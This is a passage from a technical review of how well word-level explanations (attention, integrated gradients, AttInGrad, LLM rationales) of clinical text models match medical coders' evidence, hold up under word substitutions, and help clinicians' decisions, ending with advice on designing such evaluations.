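Two kinds of training reduced the problem. Adversarial training fine-tunes the model on texts with word substitutions that make it perform badly. FAR, a method the researchers adapted from image models, also penalizes the model when a substitution changes its integrated gradients. On the Zoloft review, the worst substitution they found gave a similarity of −0.05 after adversarial training and 0.79 after FAR. The table gives the average similarity for each dataset. The "cancer abstracts" are research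 abstracts labelled with the biological hallmarks of cancer they discuss.

| Dataset and method | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug reviews, integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Drug reviews, attention | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Cancer abstracts, integrated gradients | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Cancer abstracts, attention | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| MIMIC-III discharge summaries, integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
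| MIMIC-III discharge summaries, attention | 0.70 | 0.76 | – |

The Zoloft review was an extreme case, since the average for drug reviews was 0.48 even before robust training. All these figures come from a deliberate search for the worst substitution, so a nurse's ordinary rewording would presumably do less harm. On the MIMIC-III hospital notes, integrated gradients had an average similarity of zero, adversarial training didn't help, and there are no FAR results.

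Attention was more stable than integrated gradients on all three datasets, but that doesn't make it more faithful. Attention weights can't be negative, so the cosine similarity between two sets of them can't fall below zero. A change in the attributions also isn't always an error, because a model can reach the same prediction from different words. For the model trained with FAR, the worst substitution replaced "sexual dysfunction" with "nerve dysfunction", a different side effect, so a faithful explanation might have to change a little.

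## Comparing the highlighted words with evidence marked by medical coders

Measuring plausibility requires medical coders to mark the phrases that support their codes, whereas a deletion test needs only a note and a model. Once the coders have done this, a program can compare their phrases with any model's highlights, for hundreds of codes at a time.

### Scoring the overlap

Suppose a note contains the words "Admitted with acute renal failure. Renal failure resolved." A coder marks "acute renal failure" as the evidence span for the acute kidney failure code. The table shows invented attention weights for that code.

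| Token | Weight | Marked by the coder | Above 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 0.01 | | |
| with | 0.02 | | |
| acute | 0.05 | yes | |
| renal | 0.20 | yes | yes |
| failure | 0.25 | yes | yes |
| . | 0.12 | | yes |
| Renal | 0.10 | | yes |
| failure | 0.15 | | yes |
| resolved | 0.06 | | |
| . | 0.04 | | |

A threshold turns the weights into a selection. At 0.08 the model selects five tokens, and the coder marked two of them. Precision is the share of selected tokens that the coder marked, recall is the share of marked tokens that the model selected, and F1 combines the two:

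$$\text{precision}=\frac{2}{5}=0.40, \qquad \text{recall}=\frac{2}{3}=0.67, \qquad F_1=\frac{2\times 2}{5+3}=0.50$$

Exact span F1 is stricter because it gives credit only for an unbroken run of tokens that starts and ends where the coder's span does. Here the model's run goes from the first "renal" to the second "failure", so its span F1 is 0. Position-independent F1 is more lenient because it counts matching words wherever they appear. If we count each distinct word once, the model has selected "renal", "failure" and a full stop, and its F1 rises to 0.67. This measure can also give credit for a wrong match, for example when "hr" means "hour" in one place and "heart rate" in another.

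Researchers usually choose the threshold that gives the highest token F1 on separate validation documents. With a threshold of 0.30, the model in the example would select no tokens, which counts as an empty explanation. Attention is prone to empty explanations because a code's weights sum to 1. At most 14 tokens can have a weight above 0.07, and there may be none if the model spreads its attention over a hundred tokens.

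The second "renal failure" in the note supports the code about as well as the first, yet it counts as two errors. If the coder had marked both mentions, the same highlights would have an F1 of 0.80.

### Two sets of marked evidence

Most of this research relies on *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023), a dataset built from 302 MIMIC-III admissions. Two teams of two professional coders marked the evidence. The Inpatient team, which coded for hospital billing, marked "sufficient" evidence in all 302 admissions, so its coders could stop once they had enough to justify a code, as they would at work. The Profee team, which coded for doctors' professional fees, marked "complete" evidence, meaning every supporting span, in 52 of the admissions. The Inpatient team marked about 1.2 spans per code and the Profee team about 3.4. Spans average only about two tokens.

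Before starting, the coders in each team marked the same three admissions independently. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), was 0.53 for Inpatient and 0.24 for Profee. They then reviewed each other's work, and a supervisor settled the remaining disagreements, which raised alpha to 0.97 for Inpatient and 0.96 for Profee. *Code Like Humans* cites the later figures as a sign of quality, but they measure agreement after discussion, while a model's choices are compared with the coders' without any discussion. Some of the early disagreement was harmless, because the coders had often marked the same phrase in different places, as in the renal failure example.

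The markings also contain mistakes. Coders sometimes highlighted "effusions" where "bilateral pleural effusions" would have been right. Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, found a code for past nicotine dependence whose only marked evidence was "in the distant past". They also checked whether the sufficient evidence was a strict subset of the complete evidence. Among 331 codes that both teams had assigned to the same notes, this was true of only 55. (Identical markings don't count as a strict subset, so real disagreement is less common than this suggests.)

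Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, object that MDACE's coders assigned codes from scratch, so their codes often differ from the MIMIC-III codes that models learn to predict. They tested PLM-ICD on the same admissions and found that 78% of its eight most probable codes for each admission were correct by the original labels and 55% by MDACE's.

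Their own dataset, RD-IV-10, consists of 150 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV with the ICD-10 codes the hospital had assigned. The annotator received the codes and highlighted everything that supported them, including drugs and indirect remarks. On average, each document has about 36 highlighted spans for 15 codes, and each span is 5.4 tokens long.

RD-IV-10 isn't a gold standard, even though it has more marking. One person with a bachelor's degree in medicine annotated all of it, and a second, with a master's degree, checked some of the codes in 13 documents. The token F1 between the two averaged 53.3, so a model with a score of 50 would agree with an annotator about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Some annotations are also debatable. For example, the evidence for long-term use of anticoagulants includes Plavix, an antiplatelet drug whose long-term use has a separate code.

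Still, the broader marking avoids some unfair penalties. Li and colleagues show an MDACE document with the code for long-term antiplatelet use, where the only marked evidence is "plavix 75mg" in the admission medications. The discharge medications include "Clopidogrel 75 mg", the same drug under its generic name. A model that highlights clopidogrel would lose precision even though the word also supports the code.

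### Training attention to match the coders

Cheng and colleagues used MDACE to measure how well attention finds the coders' evidence, and then to improve it. Their model was EffectiveCAN, a convolutional network with label-wise attention. To supervise the attention, they added a term to the training loss that grows as a code's attention vector $a$ departs from the marked evidence $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{codes}}+\lambda\,\text{KL}(a,\,y)$$

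With 181 marked documents for training, token F1 on the test documents rose from 36.2 to 43.0 and position-independent F1 from 47.7 to 56.8. Exact span F1 improved less, from 25.3 to 27.8. In a sample of 50 outputs, the model reproduced 30 of the 33 one-token spans exactly but only 3 of the 17 longer ones. For "peptic ulcer disease" it highlighted only "peptic", which would probably still lead a coder to the right line.

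Cheng and colleagues also ran the supervised model on the notes from both teams. Ignoring position raised precision from 37% to 69% where coders had marked sufficient evidence, but only from 33% to 41% where they had marked complete evidence. Many apparent errors in the sparsely marked notes were therefore words that a coder had accepted elsewhere in the same document.

### Attention, gradients and their product

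*An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024) gives the most thorough comparison of attention with gradients. They trained PLM-ICD with ten random seeds, using a slightly different attention layer that made training more stable. The test set was 61 MDACE discharge summaries with sufficient marking.

They noticed that attention and Input×Gradient often made different mistakes, so they multiplied the two. For token $n$ and code $j$, their AttInGrad score is

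$$s_{jn}=A_{jn}\cdot\left\|x_n\odot\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_n}\right\|_2$$

Here $A_{jn}$ is the attention weight, $x_n$ is the token's input vector, and $f_j$ is the model's output for the code. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The score is never negative because it uses a norm. To rank high, a token needs both a large attention weight and a large gradient score. A full stop with an attention weight of 0.40 and a gradient score of 0.1 gets a combined score of 0.04, while "sepsis" with 0.25 and 0.8 gets 0.20.

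The table gives averages over the ten seeds, with the standard deviation of F1 between seeds in brackets. Every row except the last gives results for explanations of the ordinary model, which was trained only on codes. The last row gives results for a model whose attention was also trained on the marked evidence, as in Cheng and colleagues' method.

| Method | Token F1 | Empty explanations | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
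|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.4 (0.1) | 64.7% | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Attention rollout | 3.1 (0.2) | 0% | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Input×Gradient | 31.6 (1.2) | 9.5% | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.9 (3.2) | 5.2% | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Attention | 36.6 (5.3) | 21.1% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 (3.2) | 3.0% | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Supervised attention | 42.2 (3.7) | 13.5% | 0.84 | 0.42 |

Attention matched the coders' evidence better than gradients did, but it left a fifth of the codes without an explanation. AttInGrad matched the evidence more closely than attention, left fewer codes unexplained, and nearly equalled supervised attention. Rollout, which is supposed to correct for mixing across layers, was close to useless here.

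The result seems fairly robust. When Edin and colleagues retrained the ordinary model without MDACE's training documents and tested it on 242 documents, the F1 scores were 36.4 for attention, 32.0 for Input×Gradient and 41.5 for AttInGrad. LIME and SHAP took about 45 minutes per document on a fast graphics processor, so the researchers tested them on only one trained model. LIME scored 36.1 and SHAP 21.5, compared with 38.3 for that model's attention.

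All these scores include codes that the model failed to predict. Attention had an F1 of 39.6 and left 9% of explanations empty for codes the model predicted correctly, compared with 27.7 and 47% for codes it missed. A coder who sees highlights only for suggested codes would therefore see somewhat better highlights than these scores suggest, at least when the suggestion is right.

### Punctuation and the random seed

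Edin and colleagues report that attention and AttInGrad varied about three times as much between seeds as the gradient methods did. The gap was smaller for integrated gradients, which also varied a good deal.

Much of attention's variation came from punctuation tokens. They made up 32.2% of the test documents but only 5.8% of the marked evidence, and they often ranked among attention's top five tokens. The seeds with the most punctuation in the top five had the lowest F1, with a correlation of −0.89 across the ten seeds. For Input×Gradient the correlation was −0.50, and both the share of punctuation and the F1 varied much less.

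To see how much of AttInGrad's advantage this explained, Edin and colleagues set the scores of all punctuation tokens to zero. Attention's F1 rose from 36.5 to 40.2 and AttInGrad's from 41.5 to 42.4, while Input×Gradient's barely changed. This removed more than half of AttInGrad's lead over attention. The remaining lead of about two points suggests that the gradient also corrects other errors, though it is small compared with the variation between seeds.

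Edin and colleagues suspect that full stops receive attention because their vectors hold information from other words. By the last layer, the vector at a full stop may contain information about "endocarditis" from earlier in the sentence, which the attention layer then reads from there. The training loss doesn't reward the encoder for keeping information at the word it came from, so models trained with different seeds may store it in different places. If this is right, a highlighted full stop correctly shows which position the attention layer used but not which word the information came from, and filtering punctuation from the display would not recover that word.

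The deletion tests fit this account. Seeds that gave punctuation more attention also had lower comprehensiveness (a correlation of −0.86), as expected if masking a full stop leaves the source of its information in place. Input×Gradient, which traces the output back to the input words, showed no such correlation. Edin and colleagues didn't test the hypothesis directly, and some of the attention on punctuation may instead have little effect on the output, as researchers have found in BERT's own heads. Measuring the value vectors at those positions would help distinguish the two explanations.

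### Does better agreement mean a more faithful explanation?

In the faithfulness tests, Edin and colleagues masked up to 100 tokens and measured how far the model's output fell as a share of the original. Masking attention's top tokens reduced the output by 82% on average (its comprehensiveness), against 75% for Input×Gradient and 3% for random tokens, so attention clearly identifies words that matter to this model. But attention had worse sufficiency than Input×Gradient (0.29 against 0.17, where lower is better), which means its top tokens left out more of what the model needed. AttInGrad had the best comprehensiveness and came between the two on sufficiency.

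Supervised attention agreed best with the coders but had the worst sufficiency of the serious methods. The comparison involves two different models, and Edin and other colleagues showed in their work on normalized AOPC that scores of this kind aren't comparable between models. It therefore doesn't support the conclusion that training on marked evidence makes explanations more convincing and less faithful. Gradient scores also had worse sufficiency in the supervised model (0.26 against 0.17), which suggests a difference in how missing text affects the two models.

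Gradients are better evidence than attention of what the supervision changed. If training on the marked evidence had made the model rely on the same words as the coders, every method's highlights should have matched the coders' more closely. Attention's F1 rose by 5.6 points, but Input×Gradient's rose only from 31.6 to 32.0, and the accuracy of the predicted codes stayed the same. Edin and colleagues infer that the supervision mainly makes attention a better explanation and leaves the way the model reaches its predictions largely unchanged. It may do this by making the encoder keep information at the position of the word it came from.

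Edin and colleagues aimed to match supervised attention without using marked evidence. They tried three kinds of training that should discourage a model from using irrelevant words. The paper's best-known combination is AttInGrad with token masking, which trains the model to make the same predictions from about a tenth of its input. This combination reached an F1 of 41.9, hardly more than AttInGrad with ordinary training, so AttInGrad itself accounts for most of the improvement. As Beckh and colleagues point out, Edin and colleagues still used marked evidence to set the threshold.

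### What the best models find and miss

Highlights with an F1 as low as 42 may still be good enough for a coder who only needs to find the right line, since they don't have to cover every word. Beckh and colleagues therefore sorted the explanations into categories meaningful to users. They took two of Edin and colleagues' trained models, one supervised and one unsupervised, and computed AttInGrad scores for the 586 cases in the 61 test documents.

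An exact match has the same tokens as the coder's evidence. A proximate match includes at least one token from every marked span, and any extra tokens lie within ten tokens of a marked span. A partial match misses a span or includes tokens farther away. The other two categories are no overlap and an empty explanation.

The supervised model selected at least one correct token in roughly 80% of cases. Beckh and colleagues chose the model of each kind with the best explanation scores, so an average seed would probably do worse. Selecting one correct token also doesn't make an explanation precise, because partial matches include explanations with many irrelevant words. The unsupervised model had fewer exact matches and missed completely more often, but the two models fell into the same category in 74% of cases.

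When the selected words didn't overlap with the coder's, they still had the same meaning about half the time (46% for the supervised model and 53% for the unsupervised one). Two of the researchers, who had basic medical knowledge, judged this by comparing the words in every such case. The models had typically selected another mention of the condition, and in one case they selected "hypertension" in four places. The researchers judged the words without their context, so a few of the matches may have been negated or about a relative.

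Other errors were real. Neither model found "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA", which the tokenizer had split into nine pieces because it was in capitals. Sometimes a model selected a drug along with the disease, such as "acyclovir" with "shingles". A drug given after the diagnosis doesn't justify the code, but the model may well have used it to predict the code, so whether selecting it counts as an error depends on what the highlight is for.

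The evaluation leaves out the codes that a model predicts wrongly, because coders marked no evidence for them. Beckh and colleagues recommend at least reporting how many there are. A convincing highlight could do the most harm in these cases, by persuading a coder to accept a wrong code.

### Rationales from a large language model

Li and colleagues compared PLM-ICD's attention with highlights from Gemini 2-Flash, a large generative model from Google. They gave Gemini a discharge summary, one code and the code's description, and asked it to copy out the related spans. A program then located these spans in the summary.

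On 64 documents from RD-IV-10, Gemini's spans had a position-independent token F1 of 37.3, while the 200 tokens with the highest attention weight for each code in PLM-ICD scored 8.8. In Li and colleagues' detailed tables, however, 8.8 matches the result for the top 10% of tokens, and exactly 200 tokens give about 8.5. They conclude that the attention of coding models doesn't align with human explanations.

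That conclusion is too strong, because the fixed number of tokens nearly guarantees a low score. The annotator marked about 13 tokens per code, so a selection of 200 must consist mostly of errors. The published counts make it possible to work out a ceiling. PLM-ICD's selections contained 120,777 distinct tokens in total and the annotator's 10,269. Even if the model had found every one of the annotator's tokens, its F1 would have been

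$$\frac{2\times 10{,}269}{120{,}777+10{,}269}=0.157$$

PLM-ICD found 56% of the evidence marked by the coders, not much less than Gemini's 62%. The difference lies almost entirely in precision, which was 4.8% for PLM-ICD and 26.7% for Gemini. In a version of PLM-ICD trained on the 50 most common codes, selecting 50 tokens instead of 200 raised the F1 from 5.6 to 12.2. That is still far below Gemini, so the gap is probably real but smaller than it looks.

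For the same reason, the 8.8 is compatible with the 36.6 that Edin and colleagues measured for attention. They tuned a threshold to maximize F1, which lets the number of selected tokens vary from code to code. They also counted a token as correct only if it was in the right position, and by that measure PLM-ICD scored 4.3 in the study by Li and colleagues. The two studies also used different versions of PLM-ICD, different code systems and different instructions for annotators. To tell whether one model's attention is more plausible than the other's, we would need to compare them on the same documents with the same rule for selecting tokens.

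Gemini's score also depends on whether the prompt shows what the annotator tends to mark. When Li and colleagues added examples of marked evidence from five documents to the prompt, Gemini's F1 for high blood pressure rose from 32.2 to 66.4. Most of the gain came from selecting fewer distinct tokens, 152 instead of 411. Gemini could presumably recognize high blood pressure just as well without the examples, but they showed that the annotator mostly marked the condition's name.

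### Why one model's rationale can't explain another's prediction

The same 200 tokens agreed poorly with the annotator, but the faithfulness results show that they contained most of what the model needed. With the full text of MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, 69.8% of PLM-ICD's eight most probable codes were correct. With only the 200 most attended tokens, about 13% of the text, the figure was 63.1%, and with those tokens removed it was 36.3%. These figures measure the accuracy of the codes as a group, so they don't show that the highlights are right for any particular code.

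Gemini's spans are more plausible, but Gemini had no access to PLM-ICD. It received only a note and a code, so it would have highlighted the same words whichever model had assigned the code. For example, two coding models might both assign the code for heart failure to a patient, one because of the words "congestive heart failure" and the other because of the cardiology ward's letterhead. Gemini would highlight "congestive heart failure" for both, and the hospital would not find out that the second model had relied on the letterhead.

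Such a rationale can still help a coder, who has to decide whether the note supports the code, regardless of how the first model arrived at it. But the prompt calls for related spans without mentioning that there may be none, so when the suggested code is wrong, Gemini may return text that merely looks relevant.

Li and colleagues also used Gemini's spans as training data. When they trained PLM-ICD's attention to match them, its F1 with 50 tokens rose only from 12.2 to 13.2. They had more success training a model to find the spans itself and label each with a code, so that a document's codes follow from its labelled spans. This model matched the annotator's exact spans more often than Gemini did (an F1 of 26.5 against 18.2). Its highlights are at least a step in producing the codes, although it remains unclear why the model labels a given span. It predicted the codes less accurately than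 PLM-ICD, with an average F1 over the 50 codes of 53.5 compared with 61.1.

Deleting the words Gemini picked from PLM-ICD's input, with random deletions as a control, could show whether those words affected PLM-ICD's predictions. Any evidence about why PLM-ICD made a prediction would then come from the deletion test, and Gemini would only supply candidate words.

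## Having clinicians judge the highlighted words

Outcomes such as readmission have no coder's evidence to compare the highlighted words with, so researchers can ask clinicians to judge the words instead. They have asked clinicians three different questions, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the others.

| Question | What the answers can establish | What they leave open |
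|---|---|---|
| Do these words look relevant? | Whether the highlights make medical sense to the rater | Whether the model used the words, and whether it overlooked better ones |
| Would you have chosen the same words? | How closely the highlights match a clinician's own reading, including what the model left out | Whether the model used the words, and who is right when the two lists differ |
| Do you decide better when you see them? | Whether the highlights affect accuracy, speed or reliance on the model | Whether the highlights are faithful, since an unfaithful one can still help |

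### Do these words look relevant?

Asking clinicians whether the highlighted words make sense is the easiest way to evaluate highlights, and highlights pass this test easily. A clinician who sees "dyspnea" highlighted beside a high predicted risk of readmission can readily think of a reason the word would matter, even if it is just as common in the notes of patients who were never readmitted.

The best-known rating of this kind comes from the study that introduced CAML, a convolutional coding model with label-wise attention. Mullenbach and colleagues randomly sampled 100 codes that the model had predicted. For each code, they showed a physician one snippet from each of four methods, without naming the methods. The physician selected every snippet that adequately explained the code and could mark some as highly informative.

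| Source of the snippet | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

(The paper doesn't make clear whether the first column includes the second.)

The description method picks the four-word phrase in the note that is most similar to the code's official description, without using a prediction model. Yet it did about as well as CAML's attention, so a physician's approval can't show that a snippet affected the prediction. The comparison slightly favoured the description method because Mullenbach and colleagues left out the cases where it found no match, about 12% of the total. With one physician and 100 codes, a difference of two could also easily be due to chance.

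For one code, an aneurysm of an abdominal artery, CAML and the logistic regression picked the same snippet, and the physician found it informative. The two models may have arrived at the code in quite different ways, but the rating can't show whether they did.

Feng and colleagues had a physician rate whole sentences. Their model predicts sepsis and death in intensive care, using one attention vector over all the sentences in a patient's notes. They showed the physician the prediction and at most 20 sentences per patient, and the physician decided whether each sentence helped to explain the prediction. For mortality, the physician judged 62% of the sentences helpful for patients who died and 83% for those who survived. Among the four sentences with the most attention, the figures were 76% and 86%, which suggests that the lower-ranked sentences added less to the explanation.

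For sepsis, they counted patients instead of sentences. The explanation for a patient with sepsis passed if at least one sentence was helpful, and 96% passed. This rule is lenient because these patients had about 16 displayed sentences each. If each sentence had an independent 20% chance of being helpful, 97% of the explanations would pass. The explanation for a patient without sepsis failed if any sentence was unhelpful. Of these explanations, 74% passed, but sentences with no bearing on sepsis counted as helpful.

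Feng and colleagues worked out these rules with the physician for medical reasons. Low blood pressure, for example, has many causes and supports a prediction of sepsis only alongside signs of infection. But the rules make it hard to compare the sepsis percentages with those for mortality, let alone with another study's. The physician also saw only correct predictions.

Ratings can also disagree with deletion tests, as they did in a German study of care needs. In *Explaining care need assessment surveys*, Şerbetci, Blüher and colleagues (2025) trained a German clinical BERT on 72,680 applications for long-term care benefits to predict the overall level of need and the scores for six areas of life, such as mobility and cognitive skills. They combined the attributions from many applications to list the top 20 phrases for each of the seven predictions. One of the researchers then judged whether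 each phrase belonged to the area being predicted, a different area or none.

With integrated gradients, 87% of the phrases belonged to the right area. The figure was 86% with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the layers while keeping its total constant. For lists from a simple word-count model, it ranged from 58% to 75%.

The researchers then removed words from 500 test applications in order of their overall ranking. The list from integrated gradients had the best human rating but did about as badly as a random ranking. When they ranked words separately for each application, LRP clearly beat integrated gradients, although the rater had found almost no difference between them.

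The way they built the lists may explain part of the mismatch. They gave extra weight to phrases whose scores were concentrated in one area of life, and the rater judged exactly that, whether a phrase belonged to its area. A phrase can be typical of mobility problems without having much effect on the model's output. Without the extra weight, the rater still approved 83% of the phrases, but most of them occurred only once or twice in the collection, so they would be of little use for understanding care needs in general.

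### Would you have chosen the same words?

Asking clinicians to pick the important words themselves also shows which ones the model left out. *Exploring the performance and explainability of fine-tuned BERT models* (Talebi, Tong and colleagues, 2024) compares clinicians' choices with the model's for brain MRI orders at Stanford. When a doctor orders a scan, a radiologist reads the stated reason and chooses a protocol, which determines the images to take. The dataset contains 88,000 orders from 2018 to 2021, covering the ten most common protocols other than the default routine brain scan.

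BioBERT did best at predicting the protocol, with an F1 score of 0.92, followed by ClinicalBERT (0.91) and plain BERT and RoBERTa (both 0.89). The best of the older methods reached 0.85. A neuroradiologist was more accurate than BioBERT on eight protocols and tied with it on the other two.

Talebi and colleagues scored the words with integrated gradients and checked the scores by deleting words. Removing the most important word lowered BERT's F1 from 0.89 to 0.62, while removing the least important lowered it only to 0.86. This is good evidence that the top words affected the model's predictions, though a randomly chosen word would have been a stricter control.

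For each protocol, the researchers averaged each word's attribution across the orders and listed the words with the highest averages. A radiologist also scored words by their influence on the choice of protocol, giving 1 to words with a strong influence, 0.5 to those with a slight influence and 0 to neutral words. The researchers averaged these scores in the same way and compared the resulting lists with those from BERT.

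| Protocol | Both lists | Radiologist only | BERT only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | common terms for brain tumours | "cyberknife" (a radiation treatment) | "post", "stereo", "treatment", "rule", "date" |
| Seizure | "seizure", "epilepsy", "visualase" (a laser treatment) | "hippocampus", "temporal lobe" | some non-specific words |
| Stroke | specific, frequent stroke terms | symptoms of stroke, "cva" (an abbreviation for stroke) | a few generic words |

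Both lists contain the obvious words, but BERT's list lacks many of the anatomical and specialist terms. Talebi and colleagues attribute "rule" and "date" to bias in the model. That may be right for "date", but "rule" could easily come from "rule out", a phrase doctors use to name the disease they are worried about.

These results depend on one radiologist, as the paper acknowledges, and another might have chosen different words. It's also unclear whether the radiologist scored the words without seeing the model's scores. The methods section describes the radiologist scoring the words separately, while the abstract describes the radiologist reviewing the model's scores. Someone who has seen the model's list may be more inclined to agree with it.

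Averaging scores across orders can also hide disagreement. Suppose the radiologist gives "headache" a score of 1 in half of the orders and 0 in the rest, while the model gives it the opposite score each time. Both averages are 0.5, so the two lists agree on "headache" even though the scores differ in every order.

Single orders are more informative. In one, the patient had a headache, a history of breast cancer, dizziness and facial numbness. BERT gave most weight to the cancer and the headache and correctly chose the protocol for a tumour that had spread to the brain, although the dizziness and numbness could have suggested a stroke. In another, it chose the seizure protocol and gave little weight to the patient's age and a possible swelling on an earlier scan, both of which pointed to a tumour.

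The study also sorted BERT's errors into four categories:

- In 52%, the order raised several clinical questions or described a complex history, so more than one protocol could be valid.
- In 15%, the model failed to take the patient's age into account.
- In 5%, the order was ambiguous or cryptic.
- The other 28% were "flagrant" errors, where the prediction was simply wrong or the ranking of the words made no sense for it.

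If several protocols were valid in half of these cases, some of the errors may be reasonable choices that differ from that of the one radiologist who handled the order. The categories are not very precise, because the paper elsewhere attributes the same 15% to the model capturing only part of the important text, and every error on the list is a wrong prediction. Examining the errors was still useful, since a highlight that leaves out the patient's age gives developers something specific to fix.

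One way to get an independent list is to use an existing one. The Swedish Medical Products Agency receives reports of side effects and needs to handle the serious ones first. Its assessors had compiled search terms for finding the serious reports without a language model. Dürlich, Bergman and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four language models to identify these reports and computed attributions for 2,997 reports in *Explainability for NLP in Pharmacovigilance*.

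All four models gave the assessors' terms higher average scores than other words. Before fine-tuning, the averages for both sets of words were close to zero in most cases. This control shows that the attribution methods don't favour medical-sounding words regardless of what the model has learned. But the agreement with the assessors held only on average. When the researchers read the reports that the models had misclassified, they found signs that the writing style of different groups of reporters affected the predictions. A comparison with a list of serious conditions would miss this effect.

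### Do clinicians decide better when they see the words?

Very few studies have measured whether highlighted words make clinicians more accurate, faster, or too reliant on the model. Most researchers don't show explanations for individual patients at all. *Use of unstructured text in prognostic clinical prediction models*, a review of 126 studies, found them for only 6% of the prediction problems. *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis*, a review of software that sorts referral letters, found three studies that examined clinical feasibility. Only one of them assessed how clinicians interpreted the model's output, and it used two physicians.

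The other task in Feng and colleagues' study comes close to testing decisions. A physician read the highlighted sentences for 255 patients one at a time. After each sentence, the physician either predicted whether the patient would die in intensive care or asked for the next one. The physician reached a decision for nearly all the patients and was right for 69% of those who died and 96% of those who survived, an average of 83%. The physician needed about four sentences, or 0.5% of the notes, to reach a correct decision.

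A few highlighted sentences often contain enough information for a physician to make the right prediction, which is a form of sufficiency for a human reader instead of the model. This doesn't show that the highlights improve decisions, because the physician didn't also make predictions from the full notes or from randomly chosen sentences. Feng and colleagues again used only patients for whom the model was right, and these may be easier for a physician too. They suggest highlighting sentences within the full document, since the physician remarked that the same poor condition can lead to opposite outcomes depending on the patient's other problems.

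Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, tested attention displays directly, though on research abstracts instead of patient notes. Five medical experts each sorted 200 articles by type of study, such as randomized trial or systematic review. The software showed them the type predicted by XLNet, a relative of BERT, and the prediction's probability. It used a darker background, darker text or a bar under each word to show the word's attention weight in the last layer, averaged over heads. A control condition had no marking.

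On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts gave the highlighted words low ratings for helpfulness, with reported averages from 1.57 to 2.58 across displays and article types. Bars got the lowest ratings. They rated the predicted probability above 4 for every type of article. XLNet had an F1 score of 0.97 on this task, so the experts could usually accept its answer without looking for reasons.

The experts also filled in a standard workload questionnaire, with scores from 0 to 100:

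| Display | Mental demand | Frustration | Own performance (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 46.1 | 27.8 | 61.6 |
| Darker background | 37.2 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| Darker text | 49.1 | 43.3 | 50.6 |
| Bars | 48.5 | 49.4 | 59.1 |

The background display seemed to make the work less demanding, but the experts felt they performed best without highlights. With five people and standard deviations of roughly 16 to 30 points, none of these differences is reliable. Carvallo and colleagues suggest that the version without highlights benefited from being familiar. They measured opinions and don't report whether the highlights made the experts more accurate or faster. The poor ratings also apply to only one way of turning attention into word scores, so a better method might have been rated higher.

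*CARE*, a system that checks medical summaries written by a language model, provides some evidence that pointing out text can help. It flags sentences in the source document that the summary should have included. In a small randomized study, *CARE* (2026) reports that reviews covered 79% of the omitted content with the flags and 50% without them. However, the three clinicians were co-authors, and they independently highlighted only about half of the flagged sentences. Nobody scored the summaries they produced. The flags also mark omissions rather than explain a prediction.

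Trials of whole systems are more common. In Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025), *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, 15 participants coded notes with and without a tool that suggests codes, based partly on a BERT model. The tool cut the median time for longer notes by 46%, but the time difference for shorter notes and the gains in accuracy were not significant. In *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, eight coders' median F1 rose from 0.832 to 0.922 with a tool, but they saved no time. In *Efficacy of Fine-Tuned Large Language Model in CT Protocol Assignment*, on a task much like the Stanford one, a language model reduced reading time by 12% for a radiologist and 14% for a resident. These studies compare working with and without a tool, so they can't show what highlighted words would add to a suggestion alone.

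Clinicians may also rely too much on the model. The title of *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) summarizes the trade-off, and explanations may make the false reliance worse. According to DHInsights (2026), a study in *Nature Medicine* gave primary care physicians and laypeople different kinds of AI help with diagnosing skin lesions and found that explanations did harm in some situations. A persuasive highlight in a clinical note could mislead a reader in much the same way, although the study used images.

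### Designing a sound evaluation

Clinicians should mark the words they consider important before they see the model's highlights. They need the whole note and a precise question, such as "Which words raise your estimate of this patient's risk of dying within 30 days?" Words that lower the estimate need a separate mark, because a signed attribution distinguishes the two. If clinicians will also rate the model's highlights, they should do so afterwards, ideally on different notes.

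Several clinicians should mark the same notes, and the study should report how well they agree. The share of words on which they agree is misleading, because most words in a note are unmarked. Suppose two clinicians each mark 10 words in a 100-word note and have 6 of them in common. They agree on 92 words, the 6 that both marked and the 86 that neither did. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.92-0.82}{1-0.82}=0.56$$

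Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each clinician had marked 10 words at random (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). The F1 score between the two lists is 0.60, which is the figure to compare a model's score against.

Ratings also need controls, and raters shouldn't know the source of each highlight. One control should be random words, equal in number to the model's and similar in kind. If the model highlights nouns and the control consists of "the" and "with", clinicians will rate almost any method above the control. Another control should be highlights from a method that doesn't depend on the model, such as the description method in the CAML study. If clinicians like those highlights just as much, their approval of the model's highlights isn't evidence about the model. A third control, highlights from an untrained version of the model, as Dürlich and colleagues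 used, helps rule out a bias built into the attribution method.

Wrong predictions should be in the sample, with enough of them to analyse separately, because they are where a clinician most needs a warning.

A study that measures clinicians' decisions needs at least three conditions: the note alone, the note with the prediction, and the note with the prediction and highlights. A fourth condition, with random highlights, would show whether the choice of words matters or whether any highlighting looks convincing. Each clinician can work under every condition, as in the Scandinavian coding trial, with different notes for each condition and in random order.

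The results should show accuracy separately for right and wrong predictions. Suppose clinicians see 100 cases and the model is right in 80 of them:

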